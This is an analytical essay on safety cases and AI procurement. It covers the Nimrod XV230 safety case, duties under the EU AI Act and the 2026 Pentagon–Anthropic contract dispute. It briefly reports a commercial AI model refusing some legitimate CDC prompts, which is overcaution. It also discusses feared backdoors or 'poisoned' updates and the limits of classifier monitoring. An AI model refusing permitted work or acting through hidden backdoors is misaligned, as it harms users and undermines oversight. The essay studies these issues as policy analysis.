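A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and describe how it is controlled. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A safety case can cover dangers that an acceptance test cannot easily reproduce, such as a fuel fire at altitude. British military regulations made safety cases compulsory for aircraft in September 2002.

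### How three organisations passed the same hazard

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team for the aircraft did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

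When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning without a risk category. Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct. For many open hazards, BAE had offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

A safety case can legitimately contain open hazards, since the buyer can use them to decide where to look next. BAE was at fault for giving its customer the impression at the handover meetings that the job was complete. Haddon-Cave found that BAE "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards remained open.

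The project team could have discovered this if it had read BAE's reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without proper supervision, and it did not involve enough of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. After signing off BAE's work, the team, as the buyer, assessed the outstanding hazards itself and mistakenly labelled H73 "Tolerable".

QinetiQ was supposed to check BAE's work independently. Its representative at the critical meeting was poorly briefed and asked no probing questions, and QinetiQ later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. An adviser that signs off documents it hasn't read makes matters worse, because its signature reassures everyone else.

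Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, knew that the safety case existed. He also said that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturer. This claim is too simple, since his own review shows that the ministry's team did the last phase, including the decision about H73.

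Haddon-Cave was confident that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. It would very probably have identified the danger, which was obvious once someone considered the duct and the fuel together. It is less certain that the ministry would have acted in time. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave called this a missed "wake up call", and the fleet kept flying with the same basic hazard for almost two more years.

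### BAE's response

The day after publication, BAE accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised unreservedly. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) also says the company had already made improvements after an earlier inquiry. It does not address the finding that BAE had deliberately kept the number of open hazards from its customer. This was a significant omission because concealing unfinished work is a problem of honesty, not just of procedure.

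BAE also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. It had some grounds for saying so, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. The investigators disagreed about where the fuel came from, and Haddon-Cave considered three possible sources. However, he had no doubt that the hot-air system ignited the fuel, whatever its source, and BAE had not assessed that hazard.

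BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, was less apologetic when asked about the review at a public lecture that November. He replied that the review included interviews with only 19 BAE officials and that he would not be blown off course, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). The group was protesting outside the lecture, so it is not a neutral source. Nineteen interviews are enough to establish what happened at a few handover meetings if they include the people who were there, but may be too few to judge the culture of a company with about 105,000 employees.

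### Which explanation fits best

BAE had a conflict of interest. It had to find fault with designs it had inherited from its predecessors in order to find the fire hazard, and it wanted the customer to accept the work as finished. This could explain why BAE kept quiet about the open hazards. But QinetiQ, which had not designed the aircraft, and the project team, which had every reason to want it safe, both approved the safety case. A contractor with no stake in the design might have been more candid about its unfinished work, but the ministry would still have had to read what it produced.

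Lost expertise explains Deepwater better than it explains Nimrod. The ministry had weakened itself, and the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how it abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, gave up full airworthiness audits and let its engineering skills decline. But noticing that 40% of the hazards were open did not take rare skills. The ministry also still employed people at RAF Kinloss who knew how and where the aircraft leaked, but nobody asked them to help. The Coast Guard had engineers who understood the National Security Cutter's weakness but could only advise. Both buyers had some of the expertise they needed but did not give it to the people making the decision.

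Cost pressure made this neglect more likely. After a 1998 defence review, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in about five years, while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the Nimrods. A team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness warned in 1998 about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. In the notes of a meeting on the team's report, the warnings were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The head of the Nimrod project team told Haddon-Cave he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior supervision above him. One former officer said that by 2004 people got ahead by being on top of their budgets.

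Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant cause of the loss, though no excuse for the individuals. The pressures do not explain BAE's conduct, since the ministry's savings targets gave the company no reason to mislead anyone. The ministry still paid several hundred thousand pounds for a safety case, but did not have anyone take the few days needed to read it.

Only the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" explains the conduct of all three organisations. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, so those involved treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed. If everyone expects the answer to be "safe", a contractor can leave a hazard open without much worry, an adviser can sign without reading, and a project team can call a fire risk tolerable.

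A long safe record is weaker evidence against rare disasters than people tend to think. If the chance of a fatal fire on each flight is p, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has made 30,000 flights without such a fire. The risk could still be one in 10,000 per flight. At that risk, a fleet making 1,000 flights a year would lose an aircraft about every ten years.

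The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. The Nimrod had flown for about 20 years before it received its permanent refuelling equipment, and in 2006 it was older and busier than ever. Its early flights therefore provided little information about the risk of refuelling an ageing aircraft in the air.

The assumption that the Nimrod was safe explains why nobody looked closely, but the division of work determined how much had to go wrong for the hazard to be missed. The project team relied on BAE to do the analysis and on QinetiQ to check it, and QinetiQ checked almost nothing. If the ministry had required one named person to review every open hazard before it paid, the general complacency would have mattered less.

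### From Nimrod to safety cases for AI

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), and set up an independent authority for military airworthiness. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for his department's part in the loss and announced a review of its contract terms with industry, according to Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched*.

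Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have the regulator and the armed services write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", because writers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is. Engineers at the University of York had similarly advised that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled".

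Others had made many of these criticisms earlier. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began publishing its reports in 2001, a railway inspector said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. BAE began work on the Nimrod safety case in 2001.

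Bringing the work in-house would have helped with one of Nimrod's problems, since RAF crews and engineers knew things that BAE's office staff did not. But it would not have been enough, because the ministry's own team misjudged hazard H73 and the manufacturer has design data that the operators lack. The safest arrangement is probably for the vendor to supply the analysis, the operators to challenge it and the buyer to take responsibility for the conclusion.

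Researchers and AI companies now propose safety cases for advanced AI systems, and developers would usually write them for their own products. Several of Nimrod's problems could easily recur. Haddon-Cave warned about goal structuring notation, which uses diagrams to link a main claim, such as "the system is safe", to supporting claims and evidence. These diagrams can grow so large that they impress readers who have not followed the argument. Haddon-Cave also cites a list of traps by Tim Kelly, an engineer at York. One is to claim in a diagram that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, while referring readers to a separate log that gives a less clear-cut picture.

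An AI developer could make the same claim about its tests while its own records contain unexplained failures. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of open problems before it asks for the argument that the system is safe, and should count the problems itself. But fining the developer for every problem still open on delivery would be a mistake, because the quickest way to close a hazard is to call it tolerable, as the Nimrod team did with H73.

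AI also makes it harder to keep a safety case up to date. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old aircraft often described the original design and ignored how the aircraft had aged. An AI system can change much faster, either through a software update or through people using it for something new. A safety case that was accurate at purchase could be wrong within months, so the contract needs to state which changes require a new safety case and who pays for it.

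British defence policy now addresses some of these problems. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod and on Kelly's list. For AI, the ministry's main directive is JSP 936, on dependable AI in defence, published in November 2024. It covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life, including quality, safety and security. JSP 936 is an internal policy, so it binds suppliers only through contract terms, which ministry staff have to write and enforce. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project team had failed to follow its own safety management plan.

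## The EU AI Act: accuracy levels and oversight measures set by the provider

Unlike Britain's JSP 936, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, published in 2024, binds vendors directly, regardless of their contracts. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

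The Act calls the vendor a provider, and the organisation that uses the system, usually the buyer, a deployer. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). This section takes the text of the articles from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act.

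### Who decides what

Suppose a city buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor of a system on the Act's high-risk list can sometimes argue that its product poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as applicant-ranking software does, so this vendor must meet the full requirements.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main limits in the Act |
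|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Vendor | Sales material counts as well as the instructions |
| Which remaining risks are acceptable (Article 9) | Vendor | It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible |
| Which measures and thresholds to use in tests (Articles 9 and 15) | Vendor | It must fix them in advance, and they must suit the purpose |
| What the instructions tell the buyer (Article 13) | Vendor | They must cover accuracy, known limitations and oversight |
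| How people can supervise the system (Article 14) | Vendor | Supervisors must be able to understand, override and stop it |
| Whether the system complies (Article 43) | Vendor | Authorities can demand the documentation |
| Who supervises it from day to day (Article 26) | Buyer | Supervisors need competence, training, authority and support |

The choice of intended purpose affects most of the other decisions, because the Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. A vendor that advertises software for finding the best candidates has to show more than one that promises to sort applications by relevant experience. Advertisements help define the intended purpose, so a vendor cannot easily promise to find the best candidates and test only how well the software sorts by experience.

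Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. In practice, the vendor makes that judgment, as it has to run the risk management system. The article does not require the vendor to ask the city or the applicants how much risk they would accept.

The rule on fixing thresholds in advance is useful because it would make it harder to lower critical thresholds while tests are under way, as US border officials did with SBInet.

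For human oversight, the vendor can build measures into the software, list measures for the buyer to carry out, or do both. Axon made similar choices when it designed the review of Draft One's police reports. A hiring vendor might let recruiters open any application and change its rank, which would meet much of Article 14. But recruiters who read only the top 40 applications will miss a good candidate ranked 300th. The article requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

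The system must also keep automatic logs. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where they must identify the people who checked each result. A vendor of hiring software has more freedom to decide whether its logs show when a recruiter overruled the system's ranking.

### What counts as an appropriate level of accuracy

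Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. A single figure would make little sense for systems as different as hiring software and face recognition. The vendor must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the city, and 50 of them would do the job well. The software recommends 40 applicants, 20 of whom would do the job well. It has wrongly recommended 20 people and wrongly rejected 30, so it is right about the other 950, an accuracy of 95%. Software that rejected everybody would also be right about 950 people and have the same accuracy.

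A vendor could truthfully declare the 95% figure and name the measure it used. A regulator might object that this measure does not suit the system's purpose, but the Act does not say which measure would be suitable. The city would learn more from the share of good candidates the system misses, which is 60%.

The vendor also has to define a good candidate. Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so the vendor may test its software against recruiters' past decisions. Software that copied the recruiters' prejudices would then score well. Epic similarly used billing codes to define sepsis, but here the city has no records to check the definition against.

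The Act offers some protection by requiring the vendor to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to address its assumptions about what the data measure. The vendor must also report performance for particular groups of people in the instructions, but only "when appropriate".

Even so, the duty to declare accuracy would improve on the voluntary FactSheets that US cities collect, which often leave out performance results.

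### Standards that are still missing

The EU plans to fill in the details through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It has regulated products this way since 1985, with essential requirements in the law and the technical detail in standards. A vendor does not have to follow a standard, but if it does, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the Commission has assessed the standard and cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

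In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, says that the late standards and delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected.

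One standard, EN 18286, is now in place. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. It also addresses performance evaluation and consultation on fundamental rights, according to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a summary by the British standards body BSI.

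A quality management standard governs how a company works, so a vendor could follow excellent procedures for planning, running and recording its tests and still count the wrong errors. In October 2026, the other standards, including those for accuracy and human oversight, were still in development.

The finished standards may not give the city a number either. The Commission will check that their requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and that their tests are reproducible. A standard that covers many kinds of AI can meet both conditions by specifying how to choose and report a measure, without setting a limit on how many good applicants hiring software may miss.

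In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". The changes simplified some paperwork, especially for smaller companies, but left nearly all the decisions in the table with the same party as before.

### Whose values the standards contain

A standard on accuracy could require vendors of hiring software to report how often it rejects good candidates, or only how often it recommends weak ones. Vendors' engineers can say how to calculate each figure, but choosing between them means deciding whose losses count. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* said that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical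 ones.

The inquiry followed a July 2025 complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which called AI standard-setting "dominated by a few large companies". The group wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes made public.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the work needs technical experts from industry and companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts on the joint committee. A small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund all three organisations.

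This reasonably answers the claim that only industry is present, but it does not show who has the most influence. The Commission holds no official statistics on affiliations, the survey results are on a restricted platform, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The number of experts also matters less than the time each can spend on drafting. The Commission acknowledged that consumer, union and similar groups struggle with the length and cost of standards work.

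It also argued in its defence that public authorities keep control of the outcome. Commission officials attend the committee as non-voting observers, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law's requirements. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after citation. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

The public enquiry became a weaker safeguard in October 2025. To save time, CEN and CENELEC now let drafts that pass the enquiry skip the final vote, and will address any comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Vendors may therefore rely on a bad accuracy measure until the standard is revised, even if a consumer group spots it during the enquiry.

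The complainant also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would shut out AI vendors and their expertise. US procurement rules make a similar exception for industry representatives who help draft specifications, but only under government supervision. Requiring experts to disclose their employers and clients would keep the vendors' expertise and let outsiders judge the balance of interests.

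The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in the process. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What the buyer still has to do

Under Article 26, the city must follow the vendor's instructions and choose competent people to supervise the software. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI. If the city has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the software and inform the vendor and the authorities.

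The city can decide how to organise its staff to carry out the oversight measures that the vendor has indicated. The article does not require the city to test the software on its own applicants first, but doing so would be wise. For example, it could interview a random sample of people whom the software ranked low.

Under Article 25, a buyer that makes a "substantial modification" to the system takes on all the vendor's duties. A change counts as substantial if the vendor's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A city that wants to set its own alert threshold should therefore ask the vendor to include a range of settings in that assessment.

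Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems (Article 27). The city would have to describe how it will use the software, which groups it could affect, what harm it could do them, who will supervise it and how people can complain, and then send the results to the authorities. The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services and to users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life or health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers.

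This assessment is a buyer's best opportunity under the Act to work out its own values. But the city can rely on an impact assessment the vendor has already done, and must follow the vendor's instructions when it describes human oversight. It could therefore complete the assessment without deciding how many good applicants it is willing to miss.

A public buyer can write the required accuracy level into its contract. The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI, last updated in March 2025, have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer, and the parties fill in details such as accuracy levels in annexes. A contract can also make these promises binding immediately, while the Act's own duties are a year away.

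The clauses have the same weakness as the Act if the city lets the vendor fill in the annexes. They also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. A city that attaches them without adding an acceptance test and a remedy could still have to pay for software that falls short of the written accuracy figure.

### Who should check the vendor

The vendor of hiring software assesses its own compliance through a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which indicates to buyers that the product meets EU rules.

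Vendors of hiring systems can assess their own products even while no standard on accuracy exists. Vendors of biometric systems can assess their own only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, specifications set by the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

There are good reasons for self-assessment. The vendor knows its training data and past failures better than an outsider could learn in a few weeks. Outside assessment would burden small companies most, and vendors would have to pay for it again after each substantial modification. Experienced AI assessors are also scarce. The Act's recitals present self-assessment as appropriate for an initial phase, partly because existing certifiers know more about product safety than about AI. Vendors that break the rules also face fines of up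 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Penalties work only if someone discovers the problem, and rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, offer them little because they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a missed job. An applicant who suspects discrimination would normally have to sue the employer, which in this case is the city.

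The case for outside assessment is that a vendor checking its own work is likely to repeat its assumptions. A vendor that thought 95% accuracy was a sensible measure when it designed the test will probably still think so when it signs the declaration. A notified body can examine the vendor's data and run its own tests if the vendor's are unsatisfactory.

But the vendor normally chooses the notified body and pays for it. The Act requires these bodies to be independent and bars them from consultancy that would compromise their judgement, but QinetiQ was also independent, and it signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it. And without a standard to assess against, an assessor could criticise the 95% figure but would have little basis for refusing a certificate.

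Full certification of every hiring system would therefore achieve little until the standards on accuracy are ready. Requiring only an outside test of the declared accuracy, on data the vendor has not seen, could work sooner and would need fewer assessors. The vendor would do the rest of the assessment. New York City offers a partial precedent, since it requires independent bias audits of some hiring software.

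## The Pentagon and AI companies: who sets the limits on military use

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence, so limits on military AI come mainly from national law, military policy and contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, openly disagreed over contract limits. Anthropic insisted on stricter limits than the Pentagon wanted, whereas ShotSpotter's accuracy score, Epic's definition of sepsis and Boeing's waivers had all favoured the vendor's product.

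The company's limits on military use were in its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its model. A general-purpose model can summarise a report or help choose a target, and no specification can list every task it might perform. Unlike an accuracy threshold, which restricts the vendor, a usage policy restricts the customer by ruling out some tasks.

### What Anthropic allowed before the dispute

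*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account and relies largely on undisputed facts. U.S. defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar agreements.

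The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Software in the government version gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. The limits therefore depended entirely on contract wording, and Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them.

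The Pentagon controlled the tests. Before each new version went into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies compared its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise this work. The Pentagon was in a much stronger position than it had been with Maven, which began without defined requirements.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every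 department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi's commentary on the dispute, called such language highly unusual.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. His main argument for the surveillance ban was that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He added that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

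Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon did object to a company having the power to forbid these uses.

Two episodes strengthened that objection. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. They may have meant this as flexibility, but the Pentagon would have needed the company's approval during an emergency. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,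 on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

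Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal letter later that day.

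### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older law, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use.

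In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misapplied section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Michael's memorandum had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling the model during combat. By the summer the government had stopped relying on that claim and was arguing instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

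On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Anthropic could not change a model already in use, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Unlike Lin, the majority concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

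Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

The majority's concern about dependence is reasonable, because a military cannot quickly replace a model built into its systems and has reason to worry if the supplier objects to some of its missions. But every AI company trains new versions of its models, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any company the Pentagon stops trusting. Buyers also benefit when vendors state in the contract what their products should not do, and vendors will be slower to do so if the statement can count as evidence against them.

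On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower threat. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The designation under the 2018 law was therefore still in force at the start of December, while the one under section 3252 remained set aside.

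### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". Yet the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it protects the red lines through the contract's wording, technology and staff.

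| Safeguard | What it rests on | Who proposed it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will not independently direct autonomous weapons | Contract wording | Not clear from OpenAI's statement | Applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Contract wording | OpenAI and the Pentagon together, announced on 2 March | Covers only deliberate surveillance |
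| The model runs only in the cloud | Technology | OpenAI, by its own account | A weapon with a network connection could still receive instructions |
| OpenAI runs and updates the safety software | Technology | OpenAI, by its own account | The software may not know what a request is for |
| OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government | Staffing | OpenAI, by its own account | No stated power to stop a use |

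The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's ban. It applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it mostly repeats rules that already bind the Pentagon. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the clause could require less. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for one document, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" without dates.

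The surveillance wording improved within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. The March addition covers tracking people with commercially acquired data, such as location records that an agency may lawfully be able to buy but would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow an analyst to collect information about Americans while looking for someone else.

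OpenAI's technical safeguards are its best reply to critics. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, and its contract keeps the model in the cloud. This rules out a drone that carries the model on board and keeps fighting after losing contact, but not a drone that stays connected. OpenAI can also run classifiers, programs that look for forbidden requests, and says these let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier would probably detect an order to attack, but it would be less reliable on a request to match two lists of names, because the same request could serve a foreign investigation or a domestic one.

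Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked in March. He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its place, and he apologised soon after the leak. OpenAI seems to have obtained more power to enforce its limits than Anthropic ever had, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did. Anthropic's bans were clearer, though. A contract could combine a flat prohibition with a way for the vendor to observe breaches, but this is close to what the Pentagon said it would not accept.

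The Pentagon's position on vendor control is also difficult to follow. Michael argued against Anthropic partly because it could "alter system guardrails and model weights". But OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can update it while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon could reply that it trusts OpenAI because OpenAI accepted its main term. However, the published wording does not specify what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful request, and in that case the two companies' positions might look much the same. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

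### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" was crude, but it had a serious argument behind it. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" need interpretation, and an officer should not have to guess during an operation how a company's lawyers would read them. If each supplier adds its own bans, the limits on the armed forces will depend on which products they bought. A vendor's restrictions can also stop work that nobody objects to. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

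This argument justifies switching to another vendor, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but it does not justify labelling the company a security risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, a letter from leaders in national security, business and technology, called that use of the law a category error because Congress had designed it to guard against infiltration by foreign adversaries.

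Anthropic's strongest argument is that it knows how Claude fails better than the Pentagon does, and that a responsible manufacturer tells customers when a use is unsafe. As with Epic's sepsis alert, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. If only ten of 1,000 vehicles are military, a model that mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for targets would attack about ten of them. A person who checks each target might catch most of these errors, but without that check the same model could be unacceptable.

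A limit based on reliability should change as the product improves. The parties could replace a flat ban with an acceptance test that measures, under specified conditions, the share of civilian vehicles wrongly targeted and sets the maximum the Pentagon will tolerate. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

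The reliability argument provides much less support for the ban on surveillance. Anthropic mainly objects to the surveillance itself, so a model that tracked Americans without mistakes would worry the company more. For this ban, it relied on its values and on a seller's ordinary freedom to decline a sale. That freedom is worth protecting, but expertise in AI gives a company no special authority to decide how much privacy citizens should have.

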